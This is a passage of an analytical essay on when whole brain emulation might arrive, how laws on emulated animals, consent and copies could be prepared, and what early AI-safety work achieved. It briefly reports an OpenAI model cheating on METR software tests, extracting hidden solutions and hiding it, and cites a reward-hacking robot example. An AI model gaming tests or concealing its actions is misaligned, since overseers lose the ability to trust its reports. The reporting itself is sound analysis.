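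But progress may speed up. Most of the money goes on proofreading. A person needs 20 to 30 minutes to check a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, software that judges whether a traced neuron has a realistic shape and cuts the human work by a factor of about 80. That would reduce the cost of proofreading a rodent neuron from $1,000 to about $12.50, close to what a billion-dollar mouse map requires, although imaging costs extra. A human map would still be far more expensive. Schons puts the first one at roughly $100 billion, at present equipment prices and with proofreading almost fully automated. His estimate of tens of billions for the whole emulation therefore assumes that other costs fall as well.

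AI might speed up the work further, but Schons doubts it will shorten the whole schedule as much as some readers hope. Emulation depends on dozens of steps that have to happen in order. Many involve cutting, staining or imaging real tissue, and faster software can't reduce the time a chemical takes to soak into a brain.

His human forecast is also for something less than WBE as defined here. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many people and behave like a typical human brain rather than a particular person. An employer could still copy such an emulation a million times, but it would have no former life, marriage or property that people could dispute. He gives no date for the further step of emulating a particular person with their memories.

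Other forecasts are mostly later. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, repeated the estimate of three to eight years for a fish or fly and put a human emulation a few decades away. One of its scientists co-wrote the 2025 report, so this isn't independent support. The neuroscientists who answered the survey on preserved brains gave a median date of around 2125. Respondents in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on the prospect of conscious computers, expected emulation only in the distant future, if at all, and probably after advanced AI. One of them cited the Human Brain Project, a European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, and thought it had fallen well short of its ambitions.

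People disagree partly because they define success differently. Schons is forecasting the first convincing emulation of a generic brain, which requires far less than copying a particular person. The disagreement may also reflect who was asked, since people who have spent a year studying how to build something tend to see how it could be done, while those who work on one part of it know best how often that part fails.

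### The fruit fly of March 2026

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of an apparent breakthrough that reached millions of people. It showed a virtual fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean dust from its antennae and starting to eat, next to dots flickering in the shape of a fly's brain. Days later the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

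Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains what happens in the video. Eon connected a model of the fly's brain to a virtual body, both of which other scientists had already built. The brain model has about 140,000 very simple neurons wired according to the real map, and the body has 87 joints. When a virtual leg touches sugar, the program activates the taste neurons in the brain model and lets the activity spread for 15 milliseconds. It then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body and converts their activity into instructions such as "go forward" or "turn left". The body moves for 15 milliseconds, the fly senses something new, and the cycle repeats.

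The company openly acknowledges the model's limits. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should affect a movement, such as the speed of a turn. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons, and the program uses only a few. The model mostly leaves out learning, hunger and hormones. Eon calls the activity shown in the visual system "decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

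Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the body produces most of the behaviour in Eon's video. Programmers had trained the body in advance to walk and groom like a fly, so the brain model only has to choose between ready-made behaviours. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into leg movements. Eon's version has none of these neurons. A short script that made the body groom if dusty, feed if it tasted sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

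Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. Preserving Hope answers that, by this logic, the brain model was already a partial upload before Eon used it, and that the word "upload" no longer indicates how much work remains. It adds that many fly researchers had thought a real upload was decades away, much longer than Schons's estimate of three to eight years. Preserving Hope also sets a higher standard, since it would require the uploaded fly to do everything the original could.

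Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another group showed that a lifelike video proves little. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) took a network wired like a roundworm's brain and trained a second network to turn the first network's activity into movements of a virtual fly. The fly walked, even though roundworms have no legs. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* presents this as a warning that the training methods can produce natural-looking movement from almost any source of activity.

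Still, a fly's real wiring seems to make walking easier to learn. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, trained a network with a fly's real connections to control a fly's body, and it learned more efficiently than networks with rewired or random connections. This is evidence that the wiring map contains useful information. It isn't evidence that anyone has emulated the fly, because a network can learn to walk efficiently without reproducing how a living fly walks.

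After the release of a male fly's complete connectome, people posted videos of fly brains that appeared to play computer games, trade cryptocurrency or control robots. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined several of these videos in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). He reports that the fly in one game had learned a single piece of music and couldn't play any other, because it made little use of what it saw.

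Anyone who treats each such video as an early indicator will soon stop paying attention. Carboncopies wants the field to agree in advance on what counts as success, and Zanichelli and colleagues want tests of how an emulation responds when researchers interfere with it. For example, scientists could use a model to predict how a fly's walk will change when they switch off a particular neuron, then switch off that neuron in living flies and compare. They could do this for a hundred neurons, then repeat the predictions with a model whose connections they had scrambled. If the scrambled model did just as well, the map of connections would have added nothing to the predictions. Eon's fly and the walking worm brain would both need to be tested this way, however good their videos are.

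Some of the missing pieces appeared in June 2026, when *Nature* published a map that covers a fly's nerve cord as well as its brain (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*). Modellers can now begin to replace the ready-made walking software with neurons. In March 2026 Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, and that claim is easy to check. The US National Institutes of Health hopes to have scanned about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, so Eon would need either a much faster way to map the rest or a looser definition of emulation.

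### From a working fly to a human brain

A fly or fish emulation that passed such tests would be the clearest early indicator so far. Schons's central dates put it between 2029 and 2034 and a generic human emulation around 2048, which leaves 14 to 19 years. Even the quickest change described earlier, the phase-out of CFCs in rich countries, took 22 years from the first warning to completion. Governments that waited for the fly or fish emulation and then moved at that speed would finish three to eight years after human emulation arrived.

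If the human emulation takes 20 years longer than he hopes, the warning time increases to between 34 and 39 years. That is about as long as the world took to phase out CFCs, and shorter than the switch to quantum-safe encryption will have taken if it finishes on time. Only the later part of his range would leave a comfortable margin.

This calculation assumes that the fly emulation arrives on schedule. Suppose it takes until 2060 because the neuroscience proves difficult, while mapping and computing keep getting cheaper. The human date might then slip by less than the same thirty years, because part of the later work would already be done. Laboratories could already have maps of mouse brains, and perhaps of a human one. The longer a lack of theory delays the fly emulation, the shorter the gap may be between it and the first working emulation of a human brain.

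## Whole brain emulation: what could be prepared in advance

If a human emulation follows soon after the first working emulation of a fly, governments will have to rely on whatever they prepared before the fly. They would need rules on emulated animals, consent to scanning and the legal standing of copies, and they would have to cope with changes in jobs and computer security. In each area, some work would be useful now, but other work done now would probably need redoing later. So far, few people do any of it. Zanichelli and colleagues left ethical and social questions out of their 2025 report on the field.

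### Emulated animals

Researchers will emulate animals before people, and nobody knows how to tell whether an emulated mouse can suffer. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a principle of analogy. Researchers should "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties" as the original and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, if a laboratory may not operate on a living mouse without painkillers, it may not do the equivalent to an emulated one. Sandberg doesn't claim that the emulated mouse feels anything, but unnecessary care wastes only some time and money, while withholding necessary care could hurt the same animal every time somebody runs the program.

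Some kinds of care would be easier in software. A researcher could block an emulated mouse's pain signals without the side effects of a drug, and could restore the mouse from a saved copy after it died. BioEdge asks whether an animal is really dead if identical copies exist, and whether repeatedly deleting copies respects its dignity. Emulation might eventually replace many animal experiments, but it could first increase the number of animals in laboratories. In a talk covered in Gizmodo's *Would It Be Evil to Build a Functional Brain Inside a Computer?*, Sandberg noted that researchers will probably have to test living animals to make the virtual ones accurate.

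Ethics committees already review animal experiments, so they could apply Sandberg's principle without new institutions. The results would depend on which animals the law protects. European Union rules cover fish larvae once they can feed themselves, but not flies. By analogy, experiments on an emulated fish larva would need a committee's approval, but those on an emulated fly would not.

Committees would also need to know which programs count as emulations. After Eon Systems released its fly video, Braathen reasoned in *Trym Braathen's Quick takes* (2026) that a full copy of a fly's brain should in theory feel pleasure and pain. Another reader was inclined to agree but became much less confident after learning how simple the model's neurons were. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint that appeared within days of the video, treats Eon's fly as a complete emulation, which Eon's own account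 of the model doesn't support, and argues that scientists can now measure digital suffering.

A research funder could avoid this confusion by adopting Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard, which defines a "whole brain" as at least 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. The funder could then require any team that expected to reach that standard with a vertebrate to apply to an ethics committee first. The threshold would be an administrative convenience, since a model with 90 percent of a mouse's neurons might also suffer.

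### Consent to scanning

Sandberg told Live Science that scanning a living volunteer would amount to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success, because mapping destroys the brain. Early scans might also be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations. Researchers would have a duty to look after them, and it is unclear whether they could store such a person while trying to make a better version. Volunteers would struggle to judge the risk. A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute notes that scientists do not agree on how good an emulation has to be, and fears that people could give up their health for a model that isn't really them.

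Legislators can't write detailed safety rules for a procedure that nobody has designed, but getting consent from brain donors is already urgent. Preserved brain tissue can last for decades, so laboratories could one day emulate a brain donated in 2026, long after everyone who knew the donor has died. Similarly, a spy can store an encrypted message until a quantum computer can read it. Brain banks could start asking donors this year whether researchers may map the whole brain, and whether they may run or copy the result. The extra questions would cost very little, and later legislation couldn't supply the answers of donors who had already died.

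### Copies and the people who control them

An emulation would depend on other people far more than an ordinary adult does. As Sandberg noted, anyone with access to its computer could erase or alter the emulation, or copy it without its knowledge. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) asked whether this makes it wrong to create emulations. He imagines a genie who offers to let a man called Balthasar turn a frozen embryo into a child. The child will have a good chance of a decent life, but will carry an implant that lets Balthasar change its personality or kill it by pressing a button. Balthasar may accept if he and everyone else can be relied on to act justly, but he must refuse if people are cruel.

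Chomanski concludes that whether it is permissible to create emulations depends mainly on the institutions that would protect them from abuse, and he expects competing institutions to do this better than one central authority. He defines someone as extremely vulnerable when they need something that only one other party can supply and that party is free to refuse. An emulation with a right to move to another hosting company would be less dependent on its current one. Lawyers could start designing this right today, because it hardly depends on how emulations work. They would need help from engineers, because an emulation that is easy to move is also easier to steal.

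Preparing detailed property rules in advance would help less. Sandberg wonders, for instance, whether each copy should start with an equal share of the original's property, and whether an inactive backup counts as a copy. Good answers depend on how many copies people make and what they use them for. Until that is known, a parliament could pass a short interim law that bans selling an emulation of a person, or running one without a licence. Such a law would be easy to correct in Collingridge's sense.

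### Jobs

Robin Hanson's prediction for wages, as he explained it in Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?*, comes from ordinary supply and demand. Once manufacturers can quickly make computers for emulations, competition pushes the wage for each type of job down to

cost of the hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies).

Suppose the hardware for one emulation costs $20,000 a year and training it as a tax lawyer costs $300,000. A single emulation has to earn $320,000 to cover its costs in the first year. If its owner makes a thousand copies, each has to earn only $20,300, and human tax lawyers have to compete with copies at that price.

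Governments could prepare by changing how they tax income and support people without work. They will need much the same changes if ordinary AI takes over office jobs, so emulation adds little to the case for making them.

### Why an earlier arrival may be safer

Hanson's prediction depends on cheap hardware, but an emulation would be extremely expensive today. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, estimates that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 AI chips, at a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The memo, written with extensive help from the AI model Claude, describes its calculations as rough.

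The memo's figures help show why Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation would be safer if it arrived early, on slower computers. Suppose an emulation costs $40,000 an hour in 2026 and the price halves every two years.

| Year in which emulation arrives | Cost per hour | Number that $1 billion a year could run without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $40,000 | 3 |
| 2036 | $1,250 | 91 |
| 2046 | $39 | 2,900 |
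| 2056 | $1.22 | 94,000 |

Running an emulation at human speed would cost about $200 an hour in around 2041, as much as a senior office worker. If emulations arrived well before then, a few rich laboratories would run a handful of them, and courts and parliaments could get used to them while they were still rare. If the first one arrived in 2056, it would cost less than the minimum wage from the start. These estimates assume that computing costs keep halving, and emulations would stay expensive for longer if progress in computing levelled off.

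Eckersley and Sandberg also thought it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. If laboratories had already stored scans of thousands of people when somebody worked out how to run them, the first emulations could come from many countries and hold many different views. If the understanding came first, whoever made the first good scan might fill the available computers with copies of one person. They call this a weaker prediction that depends more on the scenario. Scanning first can also conflict with their preference for gradual change, because the hardware overhang could let thousands of stored people start running at once if neuroscience came last.

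Computer security also affects how fast emulations could multiply. If owners can protect their computing time, somebody has to pay for each new copy to run. Otherwise, a government or a criminal gang could copy its best hacker onto hijacked computers and have the copies hijack more. Ten copies that doubled in number every week would become about ten million in twenty weeks. This is why Eckersley and Sandberg expected emulation to be more destabilising in a world of insecure computers.

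Whether researchers should publish their methods also depends on computer security. Publishing lets many groups keep up with one another and check each other's work, but if computers are insecure, it also gives the software to anyone who has stolen the machines to run it on. Eckersley and Sandberg leaned towards the more hopeful view of computer security and tentatively recommended open research and free software.

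Expensive early emulations would also be harder to steal. A thief could hardly hijack 20,000 chips unnoticed. The memo puts the wiring data for one human brain at about 2 petabytes. Copying that much over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take almost three weeks, long enough for an alert operator to notice. But a brain file would have to stay secret for as long as anyone could harm the person in it, perhaps centuries, and few encryption methods have stayed safe for even a few decades. Of the five areas, security may therefore gain most from an early start, and companies need better security whether or not emulation ever works.

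### Judging before anybody profits

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, want people to settle the moral questions well before such systems exist. They tell the story of Emma, an emulation that a company builds in 2080 by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make sure Emma is safe, the company's engineers trick her into believing she has escaped, then watch what she does. They erase her memory and adjust her brain when they dislike her choices, and they use fear to train unwanted thoughts out of her. She goes through about ten million years of experience in just under two years of ordinary time before the first customers may use her.

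Each of these steps resembles an ordinary method of alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals fit human values, and each would be grossly wrong to do to a person. Bradley and Saad describe ten such wrongs, including deception, brainwashing and wrongful destruction. They see a strong presumption against creating and aligning systems that merit moral consideration, and want developers to delay "unless and until such ethical issues are resolved", though they do not think ethical alignment is impossible.

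They start with emulation partly because it is far away. Nobody yet earns money from emulated people, so nobody has an incentive to discount their interests, whereas firms and customers already benefit from current AI. This is a good reason to hold the debate now, but later generations may not keep to its conclusions. People pushed to relax the 14-day limit on growing human embryos once laboratories could nearly reach it. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research took growing embryos past 14 days off its list of forbidden work. Britain's limit is written into law and still stands, which suggests that legislation helps an early judgement last.

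### The cost of delay

Bradley and Saad's advice to delay conflicts with Eckersley and Sandberg's view that sooner is safer. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger goes further than Bradley and Saad. *The problem of artificial suffering* summarises his case for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He proposed the moratorium because he fears an explosion of suffering in machines.

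On the assumptions in the table, a delay of ten years would let any given budget run 32 times as many emulations from the first day. It could also allow mistreatment on a larger scale, because early emulations would be too expensive for anyone to mistreat a million at once. The memo estimates that an emulation could run at most about five times as fast as a person, so one Emma would live through only ten years in the two years of testing. To reach ten million years, the company would have to run a million copies at once, on about 20 billion chips. By the memo's forecast, the whole world will have the equivalent of 100 million chips by the end of 2027.

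Delaying emulation can still be right. Creating a few suffering minds is better than creating a million, but if nobody can tell whether emulations suffer, it may be better to create none. A moratorium that stops neuroscientists but not chip makers would make the eventual arrival of emulation more abrupt, so its supporters also need a plan for hardware. Lawmakers can gain ten more years to prepare without delaying the technology by starting ten years sooner. Sandberg's argument for watching emulation supports early effort, which is compatible with the technology arriving early.

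### Half-finished emulations

Trying to bring emulation forward could also do harm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on an internet forum, accepts that a complete human emulation could be very helpful, since it would start with human values. But researchers would have to understand many parts of the brain before they could emulate all of it, and AI developers could use what was learned about each part to build systems that are more capable without being more humane. The essay argues that a project that solves between 5 and 95 percent of the problems would do harm, and predicts that most projects would fall in that range.

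This is also an objection to scanning before understanding. The essay questions whether anyone could copy a brain without first modelling its neurons and testing small circuits. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, by Sandberg and the organisation's founder, Randal Koene, is more reassuring. It concludes that emulation need not depend on understanding the brain's algorithms, and so may not help AI research much. The worm partly supports the essay, because decades with a complete wiring map have not produced an emulation. But a rule that predicts when a neuron will fire may be of little use for building better AI systems.

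One reader agrees with the essay about projects that aim at a complete emulation but defends brain mapping. This reader thinks much of what makes people kind or lonely depends on a few thousand small groups of neurons, and that scientists describe only about ten of these groups a year, so describing them all would take centuries. Maps could speed up the work and might show how to give AI humane motives. The reader considers knowledge of how the cortex learns more dangerous, but thinks maps would add little to it because so many laboratories already study the subject. The author replies that AI safety researchers have often accepted a little extra AI progress for the sake of safety, with bad results. Funders could at least ask what each project would teach AI developers if it stopped halfway.

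### If AI comes first

The memo predicts that AI will match people within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, well before human brains can be emulated. Such AI could speed up emulation research, but it could not make living cells mature faster. The memo estimates that learning how neurons change over time would take 3 to 12 months, partly because neurons grown in a laboratory need 1 to 3 months to mature. Testing the method on mice would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain 2 to 4 more, for a total of 7 to 20 months if everything goes fairly well.

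The memo also argues that money for emulation research would achieve little before then. It considers a $100 million investment whose purpose is to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from AI. The investment might bring emulation forward by 0.3 months after AI arrives, and emulations would matter only if governments had stopped further AI development and the ban held until they were ready. The memo multiplies three guesses:

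The expected reduction in risk is 0.003 (extra chance that emulations arrive before the ban collapses) × 0.01 (chance that such a ban exists and emulations are useful) × 0.1 (reduction in risk if they arrive in time) = 0.000003.

The investment would therefore lower the risk by three chances in a million. The guesses are very uncertain, and the memo leaves out the moral status of emulations. The memo is evidence against paying for faster scanners as a way to make AI safer, but it does not address whether consent forms or a holding law are worth having.

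If the memo is right about the order of events, emulation would need less economic preparation. An emulation would cost tens to hundreds of times as much as a human worker and far more than an AI system, so few firms would want one. Some people would still want to build them, whether to study disease and consciousness, as Asimov Press mentions, or in the hope of surviving their own deaths. Rules on animals, consent and copies would still matter. Bradley and Saad's argument also covers AI systems that merit moral consideration, so some of the same laws could protect both those systems and emulations.

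Governments would have much less time to write those laws. Schons's dates allow 14 to 19 years between the first emulation of a fly and the first of a person, but most of the remaining research might take place in a year or two. AI could draft the bills quickly, but voters and judges would still have to agree on whether a copy is a person, while also dealing with everything else that AI had changed. If AI of this kind arrived in 2036, the first human emulation could follow in 2037 or 2038, and the rules that applied to it would mostly be those passed before 2036.

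## Advanced AI: how early warnings and early work turned out

Advanced AI is a partial test of Sandberg's argument. A few people warned of it decades ahead, and a small group began preparing while most experts still thought it was distant. It has not arrived, but AI has changed enough since then to show which warnings were useful and which preparations lasted.

### From Turing to organised research

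In a 1951 BBC radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing said that a machine able to think might think better than people do. He believed this danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, worried in *Science* in 1960 that a fast machine might finish acting before its slower owners understood what it was doing, so their objections would come too late. He argued that they need to be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. Arthur Samuel, who had written a famous draughts-playing program, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and that only what people put into it comes out.

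In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, since that is intellectual work too. The machines it designed would design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine before 2000. He was wrong about the date, but researchers still use the idea, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites his essay.

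Turing, Wiener and Good had arguments but no measurable development to cite as evidence. A government that wanted to prepare in 1965 would have had no design to examine, and the predicted dates ranged from 35 years ahead to almost a thousand. Hanson's comparison with people in the year 1000 planning for nuclear war fits that government fairly well.

The first strong early indicator came in 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the next best entry. A few organisations were already working on the dangers of advanced AI, including a small institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000, later called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). After 2012 the field grew quickly. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute,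 a new charity, brought AI researchers and their critics together in Puerto Rico, and Elon Musk gave it $10 million for safety research. The institute chose 37 projects to fund that summer.

Organised work began in earnest about three years after the 2012 result but fifty years after Good's essay, a far longer delay than the decision delays for CFCs or encryption. Governments were slower, and held their first international summit on AI safety in November 2023.

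### How the expected lead time shrank

In 2014, Ord relied on median dates between 2040 and 2050, which match those in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey from 2012 and 2013.

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed a wider group, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions have hardly changed, so we can compare the answers across years. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article, gives the results of the latest survey.

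| Researchers answered in | Published | Respondents | Median date for an even chance | Years remaining | Fall since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2017 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | |
| June–August 2022 | 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 8 years, in 6 years |
| October 2023 | 2024 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 13 years, in just over 1 year |
| December 2024 | September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 6 years, in just over 1 year |

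*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) implies 2060 instead of 2059 for the 2022 survey, which changes little. The expected wait fell by 27 years in the eight years between the first survey and the last. If researchers had kept to their 2016 forecast, they would still have expected to wait 37 years at the end of 2024. Almost half of the fall came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

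If a government in 2016 believed society would need 30 years to adapt and aimed to finish by the median date, it could have waited until 2031 to start. Based on the 2024 answers, it should have started in 2012, before the first survey.

Planning for the median date was a mistake because it leaves an even chance of being late. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. A government that wanted to be 90 percent sure of finishing its preparations in time would have had to plan for that date.

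The dates are also less reliable than they look. Only about 10 percent of the 19,874 researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. Their median answer to the question about every *occupation* was 2098, much later than for the one about every *task*, and the 2016 survey that Yudkowsky cited had a similar gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because they now publish less, and they seem to expect faster progress than others. Among the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher,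 Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults.

In the surveys, researchers warned that advanced AI could arrive sooner than previously expected, but the results were slow to come out. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish the latest ones. They showed that 72 percent of researchers wanted more work on AI safety, but those surveyed were almost evenly split over whether AI should develop faster, more slowly or at its present pace.

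### A panel with a later date

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives a median of 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, said 2047.

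Those dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Multiplying the two gives a rough overall forecast:

chance by 2050 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent.

The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date around 2057, about 15 years later than in AI Impacts' survey.

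| | AI Impacts | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| What the machines must do | Every task, including physical ones | At least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| How well | Better than human workers | Better than a professional who outperforms 90 percent of colleagues |
| At what cost | Less than human workers | Up to five times as much |
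| Who decides that it has happened | The question does not say | More than half of the panel must agree |

The panel's definition requires higher quality and adds a delay, because a firm has to sell the system and the experts have to recognise what it is, but it doesn't require robots and it allows high costs. The definitions alone do not seem to explain why the panel's date is later. The word "occupation" may matter more, since AI Impacts' respondents also gave much later dates when their question used it. The panel's many members from outside AI research may also matter.

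So far the panel's short-range forecasts have been too cautious. The institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, a new model had reached 3.1 hours. This doesn't prove that 2050 is too late, because a benchmark can improve quickly while the last few occupations remain hard to automate. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours found that every group of forecasters it examined had moved its dates earlier, but that none looked especially reliable.

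### Which early work kept its value

In 2014 Ord advised recruiting people first, and people have been the most lasting result of the early work. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three others wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of practical research topics. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic. Christiano founded a research charity and went on to lead safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. METR, the group that now measures AI progress most closely, began inside an AI safety charity and became independent in 2023 (The Indian Express, *How do you measure an AI boom?*). Nobody could have trained these people and placed them in these roles in the few months after ChatGPT appeared.

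Institutions have a mixed record. Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute, where Sandberg and Ord worked, in April 2024, but its staff and ideas had already spread to other organisations.

Some early concepts in AI safety still applied after the machines had changed completely. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* imagined a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess and therefore covers its eyes. Ten years later, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, on software tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done.

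Other work relied on particular assumptions about AI and became less useful as the technology developed. In 2012 Sandberg, Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong analysed how to confine a powerful AI so that it could only answer questions. Companies instead connected their chatbots to the internet and let them operate other software, because customers found this more useful. MIRI had long studied how an idealised reasoner should make decisions, but this research is hard to apply to a network trained on billions of pages of text. In 2020 it reported too little progress on the main research programme it had begun in 2017, and in 2024 it turned mostly to policy and public communication.

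Many early writers expected programmers to struggle to describe human values to a machine, but language models learned a great deal about those values from ordinary text. MIRI's researchers answer that they always expected a clever machine to understand people, and that the hard part was making it care about human values.

One piece of specific research found practical use within five years. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, published a way to train an AI on human judgments. A person watches two short attempts at a task and picks the better one, a second program learns to predict the person's choices, and the AI is trained to do what that program predicts the person would prefer. With about 900 such choices, the researchers trained a simulated figure to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to make its language models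 follow instructions, and it became part of ChatGPT. The method made the models more polite, easier to direct and far more attractive to buyers.

### Did early concern hasten AI?

Critics say that people who feared advanced AI helped bring it about sooner. Records from three companies support part of this charge, since they indicate that concern about AI was one reason people founded and funded the companies.

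Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in a 2011 interview he ranked AI as the century's number one risk. He and Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through a 2010 conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel's fund became one of DeepMind's first backers.

OpenAI began partly as an answer to DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In a May 2015 email, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million, largely to gain some influence over its approach to safety.

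Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety research, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argues that serious safety research requires access to the most capable models. It also says it withheld its first Claude model from the public in 2022. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT.

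Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting others interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic of his company, but as a co-founder of OpenAI he was also in a position to know.

The second half of the charge, that these companies made advanced AI arrive sooner, is harder to test. ChatGPT clearly pushed Google and others to release products faster. But the Toronto network was not built out of fear of AI, Google researchers invented the transformer design behind today's language models, and Nvidia built its chips for computer games before anyone trained language models on them. Without OpenAI, similar systems would probably have appeared some years later.

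Defenders add that somebody was going to build these systems, and that companies with worried founders at least employ safety researchers and allow outside reviewers in. Yudkowsky never advised anyone to join a race, but that does not fully answer the charge, because people who publish warnings cannot control what readers do with them.

Whether the early concern was worth it depends on whether it led people to prepare for advanced AI or mainly to build it. Suppose, with invented dates, that without the early concern, preparation would begin in 2025 and advanced AI would arrive in 2038, leaving 13 years to prepare. With it, preparation begins in 2015 and AI arrives in 2035, leaving 20 years. The early concern then adds seven years of preparation, even though AI arrives three years sooner. But if most of the effort before 2023 went into building AI and did little to help society adapt, only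 the 12 years from 2023 to 2035 count as preparation, and everyone would have been slightly better off without the warning.

Measuring a technology can also encourage its development. METR publishes its results so that the public and governments can follow AI's progress, but The Indian Express describes companies competing for the best score on METR's chart and investors paying for data centres in the hope that the line will keep rising.

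### METR's time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve to each model's results. In a simplified form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *k* shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. A task of length *h* gives the model an even chance. If *k* is 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks a quarter as long.

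| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

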